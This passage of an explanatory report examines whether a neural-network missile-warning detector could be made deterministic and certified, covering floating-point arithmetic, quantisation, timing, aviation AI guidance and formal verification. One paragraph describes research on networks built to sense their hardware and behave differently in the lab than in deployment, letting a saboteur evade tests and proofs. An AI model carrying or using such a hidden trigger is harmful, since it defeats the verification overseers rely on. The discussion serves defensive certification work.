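According to Segura, the rewrite and other policy updates are meant to keep up with emerging technology, cyber requirements and changing Department of Defense standards, and the rewrite should also give programmes more flexibility. Her article does not mention machine learning. A new edition could explain how verifiers should treat trained weights, which would help anyone who wants to put a neural network in a nuclear weapon system. The new edition would affect the example detector only if it also extended the manual's scope to software that informs the decision to use a weapon.

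## Can a neural network run identically every time on certifiable hardware?

Engineers who call software "deterministic" may mean any of four things, and a neural network can have some of these properties without the others.

| Property | What it means for the example detector |
|---|---|
| Repeatable training | Training twice on the same data gives the same million weights |
| Bit-identical outputs | The same track always gets exactly the same score |
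| Bounded execution time | The score always arrives within a known time |
| Predictable behaviour on new inputs | Engineers can say in advance how the detector will treat a track it has never processed |

Ordinary engineering can make a small network with frozen weights produce bit-identical outputs within a bounded time, though it will run somewhat slower. Training is harder to repeat. A warning crew most needs the network to behave predictably on new inputs, which no choice of hardware can ensure.

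### Why the order of addition matters

Computers often store a network's numbers in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, the numbers this format can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. The expression (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

Each neuron in the detector may add up hundreds of products. Simple code adds them one at a time, always in the same order. A graphics processor (GPU) is faster because it splits the sum into parts, adds up the parts simultaneously and then combines them. The split can depend on the chip, the software version or how much other work the GPU is doing. Rounding depends on the order of addition, so the total can change in its last few digits.

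Suppose the detector's alert threshold is 0.9. A track that scores 0.97 raises an alert whatever order the arithmetic is done in. But a track might score 0.9000001 in one order and 0.8999999 in another, so one computer would raise an alert and another would not. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one track in five million would fall within 0.0000001 of the threshold, or one every 500 days at 10,000 tracks a day. The actual rate should be lower, because a working detector would score most harmless tracks far below 0.9.

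Experiments also suggest that such flips are rare. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier twice on the same chip, changing only the arithmetic software between runs. The outputs differed for all 1,000 test images, but no image got a different label. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five networks to run under four common software packages. In all 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic, every decision matched the original. But one package uses a less precise format by default, which changed 9 of one network's 7,854 decisions.

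Even rare changes in a network's classification matter if someone deliberately searches for them. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) shows that changing only the order in which numbers are added can make a network misclassify an unchanged input, especially one close to the decision boundary.

### A score that depends on other tracks

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers gave a large language model the same prompt 1,000 times. They turned off the random choice of words but still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

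The researchers found that results varied because the server handled requests in batches and split up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same batch would give the same results every time, but each user's answer depended on how many other people were using the server. This differs from the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

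When the researchers kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. *Detent* (2026) claims close to normal speed for a system that also fixes how the server chooses between arithmetic routines, so the slowdown may be shrinking.

A missile warning detector that processed tracks in batches would have the same weakness. A batch might hold three tracks on a quiet night and several hundred during an attack, so a developer who tested only small batches would not have tested the arithmetic used during an attack. The simplest remedy is to process each track separately in a fixed order, which is practical for a network with a million weights.

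### Training the same network twice

Small differences grow during training because each adjustment of the weights depends on earlier ones. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 training runs of a small network produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Making the calculations repeatable increased the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

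These differences can affect accuracy. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained image classifiers repeatedly with the same starting weights and data order. Accuracy still varied about three-quarters as much as when they changed both. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that settings that make training repeatable on one type of GPU do not carry over to another, and that models trained on different types can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

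An authority would therefore have to certify a particular weight file rather than a method of producing one. If the developer lost the file and retrained the detector on newer GPUs, the new version might pass the same accuracy test but miss different launches. The surety rules would have independent verifiers rebuild ordinary code. To rebuild the weights, they would need the same type of GPU and the same software, so the developer would have to preserve both.

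### Eight-bit integers

Computers add whole numbers exactly, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. Quantisation takes advantage of this by converting a network's weights and intermediate values to small integers, often 8-bit ones between −128 and 127. The processor multiplies these and adds the products to a 32-bit total, which has room for about 131,000 of them.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested two larger image classifiers on two ARM processors that multiply integers in different ways. All outputs matched bit for bit for 500 images per network. Some x86 processors, the type in most desktop computers and servers, are an exception because they have an instruction that adds pairs of products into a 16-bit total, which cannot exceed 32,767. If the products are 200 × 90 and 210 × 90, the sum should be 36,900, but the processor returns 32,767. Which sums get cut off depends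 on how the software pairs the products, so their order can again change the result.

Quantisation also changes the network. The two quantised classifiers gave different labels from the 32-bit versions on 8% and 6.8% of images, and the affected images were the same on both processors. Accuracy figures can understate these changes. In one of Rane's conversions, 4.07% of decisions changed but accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, because the conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones. Developers use sample inputs to choose the range of values that the integers represent, and two samples of 256 images produced versions that disagreed on 3.44% of decisions.

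A quantised network may not behave the same on every chip either. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) compares one quantised network across seven classes of hardware. Two machines agreed on all 1,000 predictions only if they used the same integer routines. Otherwise, they agreed on 958 to 965. One accelerator did not use the scaling factors supplied with the network, and the network's accuracy there fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message.

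The detector's developer should therefore quantise the network before the certification tests, and run those tests on the type of processor the crew's system will use. To check later conversions quickly, Rane also suggests comparing the original and converted networks' decisions on the 200 inputs where the original is least certain. This check caught all 46 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions. For the detector, these inputs would be the 200 recorded tracks with scores closest to the threshold.

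### C code with a time limit

Python training frameworks are large and would be very hard to certify. ACETONE, a tool from French aerospace researchers, reads a description of a trained network and writes a plain C program that does the same calculations. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program is predictable enough for engineers to estimate its worst-case execution time, the longest it could take to run.

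To calculate a worst-case execution time, an analysis tool finds the longest path through the compiled program and adds up the longest time each step could take on a given processor. Every loop in a simple neural network runs a fixed number of times, so the path is nearly the same for every input, whereas in much ordinary software it depends heavily on the data. The processor is harder to analyse, because a step takes longer when its data is not already in fast memory. Floating-point calculations can also take an unpredictable time. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) gives the example of a small self-driving car that needs a command every 100 milliseconds. The network's developers could not guarantee this timing without a special software library.

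Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated that a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, would need at most 29 billion processor cycles to process one image. At a billion cycles per second, that could take up to 29 seconds.

The example detector is much smaller. If each of its million multiplications took at most 100 cycles, it would process a track in at most a tenth of a second, and a normal day's 10,000 tracks in under 17 minutes. But if an attack produced 500 tracks at once, the last score could arrive 50 seconds after the tracks did. The detector's timing requirement therefore has to specify how many tracks may arrive at once.

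### More cores, or a purpose-built circuit

Running the detector on several processor cores would make it faster, but cores usually share memory. If two cores need the memory at once, one has to wait, so the time a core takes depends on what the others are doing. Under AMC 20-193, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on multicore processors, developers should identify this interference and show that their software still meets its deadlines.

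Aït-Aïssa and colleagues left a detailed study of interference out of their scope and added a safety margin instead. When they divided the GoogLeNet-based network between four cores, the calculated limit fell by only 8%, because the two slowest layers still ran one after the other. In the part of the network that could run in parallel, it fell by 46%. Tests on a real four-core processor also gave an overall gain of 8%, but the parallel part gained only 31%, probably because cores had to wait for each other. In one of ten measurements, a layer took far longer than usual. (The analysis tool did not support that processor, so the calculated limits apply to a different chip and the measurements cannot confirm them.)

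The missile warning detector would be easier to divide among cores, because each core could process different tracks. Its developer would still have to account for cores competing for memory.

GPUs and other accelerators are faster, but Aït-Aïssa and colleagues say that the aviation industry is not yet ready to install dedicated accelerators. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task, could be a better fit. Engineers can fix the order of every addition in the circuit and design each step to take a known number of clock cycles. DO-254, the hardware counterpart of DO-178C, covers the design of such chips in aircraft and would help reviewers check the circuit, but not the weights in its memory.

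The draft standard that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 treats supporting hardware, including graphics processors (GPUs) and memory, as "random hardware". That category fits a memory chip that wears out, but a failure rate would not describe the effect on the detector when a working GPU adds numbers in a different order because it is busy.

### Flipped bits in orbit

Most processing of missile warning data happens on the ground, where the atmosphere blocks most of the radiation that can flip bits in memory. If the Space Force put the detector on a satellite instead, flipped bits would be a bigger problem.

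The damage a flipped bit does depends on its position. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its lowest bit changes it by 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which would swamp every other number in the sum. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found that the error rate of an image network varied in this way with the position of the flipped bit. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which flipping a single high-order bit could make a network's output almost random. Quantisation limits the damage, because one flipped bit can change an 8-bit weight by no more than half its range.

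The satellite would need the error-correcting memory that the surety rules require, and it would also need to recheck the weights regularly, because a checksum at startup would not catch later changes. It could keep three copies of the weights file, which would take up only 12 megabytes, and use whichever value appeared in at least two of them.

Radiation can also disturb a calculation without changing the weights. To catch this, the satellite could process each track twice and compare the scores. If the detector's outputs are normally bit-identical, any difference signals a fault. Otherwise, engineers would have to allow small differences, which could hide small faults.

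### Does the deployed network match the trained one?

The developer might test the detector in a Python framework, but the crew would use a separate C program. The developer must therefore show that the two behave alike, or the test results may not apply to the C program. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), this was the main goal of the implementation process in aviation's draft standard for machine learning.

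Matching a training framework's results exactly is difficult. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes how much of the framework's behavior a developer may have to copy. Two programs can use the same formula but different number formats, add in a different order, or approximate functions such as the exponential differently. Even with the same order, a compiler may use the processor's circuits in ways that change the rounding. Controlling all of this could mean reverse-engineering the framework, which changes regularly.

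They propose a tolerance instead. Let *e* be the trained network's largest error on the test data, *d* the largest difference between the trained and deployed networks' outputs, and *R* the largest error that the requirement allows. The deployed network's error can't be larger than *e* + *d*, so it meets the requirement if

*d* ≤ *R* − *e*.

One of their test cases was again a helicopter weight estimator. Its largest error was 0.55 against a limit of 1.0, which left about 0.44 for differences between the two versions. The researchers repeated the calculation for seven other measures of accuracy, and the strictest left only 0.008.

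They then ran C code for the network on a processor designed for embedded systems. Across 4,288 samples, its output differed from the original by at most 0.0000007, less than one ten-thousandth of the margin. Versions with 16-bit and 14-bit integers also stayed within the margin, but 12-bit and 10-bit versions did not. An 8-bit version would probably have failed too, so 8-bit integers, which make outputs easiest to reproduce, may be too coarse for some networks.

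The comparison needs only the outputs of both versions, so the missile warning developer could use every recorded track, including those that nobody has labelled with the correct answer. But a comparison on samples does not prove that the difference never exceeds the margin, and Valot and colleagues leave that proof to future work. With a margin of 0.008 and a threshold of 0.9, any track that the trained network scored between 0.892 and 0.908 might raise an alert in only one version.

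The detector is small enough that the developer can avoid much of this argument by repeating the tests on the type of computer the crew uses. At a tenth of a second per track, 30,000 tracks would take 50 minutes.

There is also a security reason to do so. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) built networks that could detect features of the computer they ran on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behaviour in response. A saboteur could use this method to make the detector work correctly in the laboratory and fail in the warning centre. Mathematical proofs about the network might not reveal the sabotage, because they apply to a version that uses exact arithmetic. Tests on an identical computer running the same program would probably reveal it, unless the sabotage also needed a particular kind of track to trigger it.

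### Repeatable mistakes

If the detector raised a false alarm, repeatability would let engineers replay the track and get exactly the same score. They could then change one thing at a time until they found the cause. NORAD could not do this after its false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. Repeatability would also help verifiers compare two builds of the detector, because any difference in their scores would reflect a real change.

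Repeatability would not make the detector more accurate, because the network would repeat its mistakes too. It also would not show how the detector will handle a new track. A repeatable test result guarantees the network's score only for that exact track, and two real tracks will almost never have identical measurements. If the detector used a hand-written rule instead, reviewers could read the brightness cut-off and work out which other tracks the rule would treat the same way.

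## How does new guidance try to certify machine learning?

Aviation regulators and standards committees have spent several years writing guidance on what evidence a developer could offer when nobody can read how a neural network makes its decisions. Most of this guidance relies on learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, the training and the resulting model. It supplements or replaces evidence drawn from readable code.

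The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out in the most detail how to certify machine learning. Under its definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the developer must find and correct errors in the learning process until the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The model must also do about as well on new inputs as on its training data (generalisation), and small disturbances such as sensor noise must not change its output much (robustness). EASA regarded generalisation as the main difficulty from the start, according to Aviation Today (2021).

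Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA (2021) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft, drew learning assurance as a W. The first V ends with a trained model that has passed its tests. In the second V, the developer converts the model into a program for the computer that will run it and tests it again there.

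### Defining the operating conditions

The developer starts by defining the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list altitude, lighting, weather and geographical boundaries as possible parameters. The ODD of a landing aid for small aircraft might be limited to daylight and dry weather.

The example detector's ODD would describe whatever affects its measurements:

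| Parameter | Possible limits |
|---|---|
| Sensor | The satellite models that made the training recordings |
| Sunlight | All angles between the sun, the satellite and the ground, or all except a listed few |
| Background | Kinds of cloud, fires, sea ice, cities |
| Rocket | Stated ranges of brightness, burn time and acceleration |
| Traffic | Up to 500 tracks at once |

The list contains only what its writers thought of. A developer who had never heard of the Soviet false alarm of 1983 might leave out the angle of the sun, and it would then be missing from every later step. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA offers limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into an ODD for its learned component.

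An ODD is also less useful for missile warning than for aviation. If a landing aid does not work in snow, the pilot can land without it or divert to another airport. A warning crew can't choose when an attack happens. Excluding the weeks around each equinox would make the detector easier to certify, but the crew would have to work without it during those weeks.

### Specifying and checking the data

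Next, the developer writes requirements for the data and checks the data against them. EASA's objectives include completeness, accuracy and correct labels. Developers normally divide the data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for the final check. EASA expects these sets to be independent, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

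One way to check completeness is to divide the ODD into cells and count the recordings in each. Twelve months, 24 hours of the day, ten bands of viewing angle and five kinds of background make 14,400 cells. At 10,000 harmless tracks a day, a year of recordings would average about 250 tracks per cell. Even if the detector correctly dismissed all 250 tracks in a cell, and the tracks were independent, the developer could claim only that the false alarm rate there was below about 1.2%. Many cells would hold far fewer tracks, because fires and clouds are not evenly distributed.

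Launches are much scarcer. A collection of 500 recorded launches would leave at least 96% of the cells without a single one.

Counting would still be useful because an empty cell, such as one for high clouds at a shallow viewing angle in September, is a specific gap that someone can investigate before the detector goes into service. But counting can't reveal gaps in conditions that the ODD doesn't mention.

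### Training and verifying the model

The developer then trains the network and documents the process. EASA requires a qualified training environment only if the developer relies on the training process itself as evidence that the model is safe. It prefers developers to concentrate on the frozen model that training produces.

Verifying that model involves measuring its performance on the test set and checking its robustness, for example by changing each brightness reading by 1% and seeing how much the score changes. EASA also asks for explanations that help engineers understand the model's behaviour, such as maps showing which parts of an input influenced the output. If nobody can fully explain the model, EASA expects extra safety measures.

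The most demanding objective requires a numerical bound on generalisation. Under the usual rule for failure-free tests, the developer needs about 300,000 independent harmless test tracks without a false alarm to claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most one per 100,000. The satellites would supply that many tracks in a month, but the developer would have to draw them from a much longer period to make them nearly independent.

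The rule holds only if the developer fixed the weights without using the test tracks. Otherwise, training could have picked weights that happen to suit those tracks and no others. Suppose each of the million weights takes up 8 bits, so that there are 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> possible sets of weights. A set with error rate *p* passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability that any bad set passes is at most the number of sets times this figure, so the developer needs

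2<sup>8,000,000</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives an *n* of about 5.5 million/*p* instead of 3/*p*. Proving an error rate of one in 100,000 from the training data alone would take about 550 billion tracks, or 150,000 years of recordings. This is the crudest such bound, and statisticians have better ones, but it shows why an independent test set matters so much.

### Implementing and verifying again

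In the second half of the W, the developer converts the model for the computer that will run it and shows that the conversion has not made its behaviour worse. One way is to set a tolerance on the difference between the two versions' outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the existing processes for individual software and hardware items, DO-178C and DO-254, can't show whether the running model is faithful to the trained one, so someone has to check this after the items are integrated.

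The results apply to that computer, so if the Space Force replaced the processors in its warning centre, the developer would have to analyse which objectives the change affected, even if the weight file stayed the same. The last step is to test the whole system against its original requirements.

### What replaces the trace to code

Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Under learning assurance, they trace the requirement to the operational design domain (ODD), the ODD to the data requirements, and those to particular data sets, a training run, a weight file and the test results. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, explains that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

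If the detector reported a glint as a launch, investigators could trace the records from the weight file back to the training run and its data. They might find that the data contained no glints from high clouds, and would then know what to collect before retraining. EASA also wants systems to record data in service, partly to support such investigations.

The new chain is weaker when followed backward. A reviewer can trace a suspicious weight to the data and training run that produced it, but cannot learn what the weight does this way, so finding unwanted behaviour depends on the tests.

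### Where would attack data come from?

Recorded missile tests and space launches are the obvious source of data, but they do not resemble a mass attack, so the developer would have to add simulated launches and justify using them.

A simulator would need to model the rocket's exhaust, the atmosphere, the background and the sensor. To check it, the developer could set aside 100 recorded launches, simulate each one under the same conditions, and compare the simulated measurements with the recorded ones. The detector should also give each simulated launch nearly the same score as its recording. Good agreement would support using simulations that differ only a little from the recordings, such as the same rocket over a different kind of cloud. The developer could also insert the measurements of a real launch into a real recording of another place, which would reduce simulation errors because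 less has to be simulated.

These arguments weaken as the simulations differ more from anything on record. If hundreds of missiles rose together, their hot spots might overlap, or the tracking software might combine measurements from different rockets into one track.

Opponents do not publish the designs of their future missiles, so it would help to define the ODD by physical measurements instead of a list of known missiles. A missile with intercontinental range has to reach roughly 7 kilometres per second before its motors burn out, whatever its design, so engineers can estimate how much energy it must release and how quickly. If the tests cover the resulting ranges of brightness, burn time and acceleration, they also give some evidence of how the system would perform on a new missile within those ranges.

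This completeness is conditional. Intelligence analysts would have to judge whether the ranges are wide enough, since a missile with a dimmer or faster-burning motor could fall outside them. A new missile could also differ in a property that the ODD does not include. Still, someone can check and later revise a claim of completeness for rockets within these limits, unlike a claim of completeness for all future missiles.

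### What has been published so far

None of the European guidance was a finished rule or standard by October 2026. EASA describes the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The paper covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them.

EASA began turning the concept into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The consultation ran from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. The proposal covers supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which they don't. It leaves reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI for later. EASA told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's task may be, and that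 safety-related systems would not be allowed to keep learning in service.

NPA 2025-07 is a general framework. A second proposal should connect it to the existing rules for particular parts of aviation, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned this for 2026. The second proposal was not among the recent consultations EASA listed in late July 2026, and EASA's September paper on its AI work does not mention its publication. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper. According to EASA (2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and more autonomous systems. Comments closed on 12 August.

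The joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026. In October 2026 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The title has also changed from a "process standard" for products "implementing AI" to "development and assurance considerations" for equipment that uses machine learning, which sounds more modest.

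The standard initially focuses on supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. The committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027. The first edition stops at level C because the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. EASA will not initially accept learned components at A or B either.

The example detector uses a permitted technique, but neither body of guidance would help if an authority assigned it level A. The developer also could not argue for a lower level merely because the network is a small part of the warning chain, since EASA does not allow reductions on that basis.

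### The American approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its 2024 roadmap, which keeps existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate and starts with frozen models in less critical jobs. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an "issue paper". For its cruising-altitude adviser, Collins Aerospace submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), the data and training process, and the test results.

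The FAA was in the group that helped EASA develop NPA 2025-07, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. But the FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much weight on how a developer builds a model and too little on the model installed in the aircraft. It would rather applicants turn six characteristics it has described into requirements and support them with evidence.

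| Characteristic | What it would mean for the detector |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely its scores match the labels in the data |
| Behaviour | What it does inside its ODD, and what it does outside |
| Expected error | How often it will misjudge new tracks |
| Level of confidence | How certain the statistics make that estimate |
| Sensitivity | How much the score moves when a measurement changes slightly |
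| Data completeness | Whether the data cover every valid input |

Developers need much of the same evidence to meet EASA's objectives, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. It would matter most to a developer with excellent documentation but a mediocre model.

### Usage levels and technology classes

Industry has a parallel effort linked to IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that sorts AI by how a safety system uses it and by how well existing methods can handle the technology. The usage levels are listed below, with invented examples from missile warning.

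| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | An alert that triggers an automated response |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but unable to make automated decisions | A program that looks for faults in the sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development, for functions that can (B1) or can't (B2) decide automatically | A tool that labels training tracks |
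| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A tool that changes how many tracks reach the crew |
| D | Kept separate, so that it can't affect the safety function | A program that drafts shift reports |

The example detector could count as A1 or A2. Its crew makes the decision about an attack, but the software raises alerts on its own.

In TR 5469, the technology class matters more than the usage level. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods exist yet for Class III. Except at usage level D, TR 5469 provides no route for Class III, and it limits the other classes to learning done before the system enters service.

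Different parts of one system can fall into different classes. TR 5469 puts ordinary C++ libraries in Class I and rates deep learning models as more likely to be Class II or III. The detector's short C program would therefore be Class I. The network might be Class II for dismissing harmless tracks, because the developer has plenty of test data for that task. It seems closer to Class III for recognising a mass attack, because nobody knows how to show that the risk is low enough.

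A technical report can only provide information, so ISO and IEC are developing a fuller specification, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on this series for Class II. AI experts and functional safety experts are writing the series together, and BSI still listed it as in development in October 2025.

### Hazards with nothing broken

TR 5469 also refers to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", which deals with performance insufficiencies. For example, a car's camera may be in perfect condition and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

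ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer improves the design to handle known hazards, and searches for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and test driving until the remaining risk is acceptable. Sunlight reflected from high clouds is now a known hazard, but the Soviet designers probably hadn't thought of it.

Car makers can drive millions of kilometres and see what goes wrong. Running the detector on live data could similarly reveal false alarms, but not missed attacks.

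### Would following the guidance be enough?

There is a good case that it would at modest levels. Aviation's usual target for a major failure, which corresponds to level C, is at most one per 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating this takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred airliners could accumulate in a year by flying 3,000 hours each. The data would come from the system's operating conditions, and the steps before testing would already have exposed many of the gaps that an average error rate can hide. Conventional level C software enters service without a proven failure rate, so it would be odd to demand perfect knowledge of a network that does a comparable job.

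A developer can follow every step of this guidance and still produce a bad detector. A team could define an ODD without the angle of the sun, fill every cell, label the tracks correctly, keep the test set separate and document each training run. Its records would satisfy a careful auditor, but the detector would still report sunlit clouds as launches. The FAA's concern about process applies here, although measuring the finished model might not help, because the test set would have the same gap as the training set.

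EASA's objectives require developers to measure performance and bound generalisation, as well as keep records. The detector's developer could provide the measurements and the bound for false alarms, at least down to moderate error rates. For missed attacks, the developer could document the simulator, the ranges of missile behaviour and the reasons for choosing them, but any performance figure would come from simulated attacks. Even at level C, an authority would have to accept that figure largely on the basis of the process used to produce it.

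## What happened when engineers tried to verify or certify learned components?

Testing shows how a neural network behaves on the inputs tested, while formal verification proves mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in some range. Its best-known success is with ACAS Xu, a system that determines which way an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid a collision.

ACAS Xu's developers originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified avionics hardware. Engineers then trained 45 small networks, which together take up under three megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights, compared with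 a million weights in the example detector.

Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks could still have made mistakes on inputs between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore specified ten properties and introduced a solver to look for inputs that violated them.

### How a solver checks every input

Suppose a network has one input *x*, between 0 and 5, and two neurons. One neuron computes *a* = max(0, *x*), the other computes *b* = max(0, *x* − 1), and the network outputs *a* − *b*. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

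A quick estimate treats the neurons separately. Since *a* can be as high as 5 and *b* as low as 0, it finds that the output could be as high as 5, which does not prove the property. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is below 1, *b* is 0 and the output is *x*, which is less than 1. If *x* is 1 or more, the output is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is exactly 1. This proves the property for every number between 0 and 5 without running the network on any of them.

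A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, far too many to check one by one. The Reluplex solver also calculates limits on each neuron's value, which rule out most of the cases. Katz and colleagues found that after the solver had split on about 10% of the neurons, these limits often settled the rest.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" keeps a good score | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
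| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

In the refuted case, the solver found an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property, which 35 networks violated, turned out to be wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow, but the team later decided that such scores were acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

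### What current tools can prove

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the thirteen competing tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table shows the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on selected tasks.

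| Network's task | Input | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 5 numbers | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting how long an aircraft component will last | 400 to 800 numbers | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying small photographs | 32 × 32 pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Finding objects in a picture | 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

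The organisers of some tasks removed the easy problems, so these are not success rates for typical inputs. The ACAS Xu properties describe correct advice in a whole class of encounters, whereas the image properties usually concern local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels of one particular image change slightly.

The changes can be very slight. In one task, the tools had to prove that a network would still recognise an object after a tiny camera movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the winner succeeded in 93 of 100 cases. Another entry describes image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to be easy to verify. One classified 83.5% of its 10,000 test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar network classified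 57.2% of images correctly and was provably robust to changes of up to 8/255 on 35.5%.

The missile warning detector might be easier to verify than these image networks. A track of ten scans has only 30 numbers, and α,β-CROWN has handled networks with several million weights. A developer could take a recorded launch and try to prove that its score stays above the alert threshold if every brightness reading changes by up to 1%. A proof would be stronger evidence than testing a few thousand random changes.

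But the proof would cover only tracks very close to the recording, and an enemy decoy might not resemble any recording that closely. The proof also would not show that the original score was right. If the detector wrongly gave a glint off a cloud a score of 0.97, the tool might prove that the detector also gives every slightly different glint a high score.

### Mistakes by the verification tools

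Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a property as false without supplying a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, while another tool made 955, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

Some mistakes may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces an input that violates the property. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 problems about vision transformers, a more complicated type of network, while the overall winner proved 123. Nobody knows whether ACT's additional proofs are correct. ACT made ten mistakes on other tasks, but mistakes would be harder to catch on this one because its organisers had already removed most of the problems with easily found counterexamples.

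An authority would therefore need some reason to trust the tool, and qualifying a large, fast-changing research program would be difficult. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is an extreme case because its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It made no recorded mistakes in the main part of the competition, but that is the main evidence that it works.

The competition's organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that another program can check. This would help a certification authority, because a program that checks a proof can be much simpler than one that finds it. Engineers could then qualify just the checker instead of the whole tool.

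### Why a launch is harder to specify than a turn

Each of ACAS Xu's inputs has an obvious physical meaning, and the lookup table gives a reference answer for any combination of them. An engineer who is unsure whether a network should advise a left turn can check the table. The table could contain mistakes, but it still defines precisely what the network is supposed to imitate.

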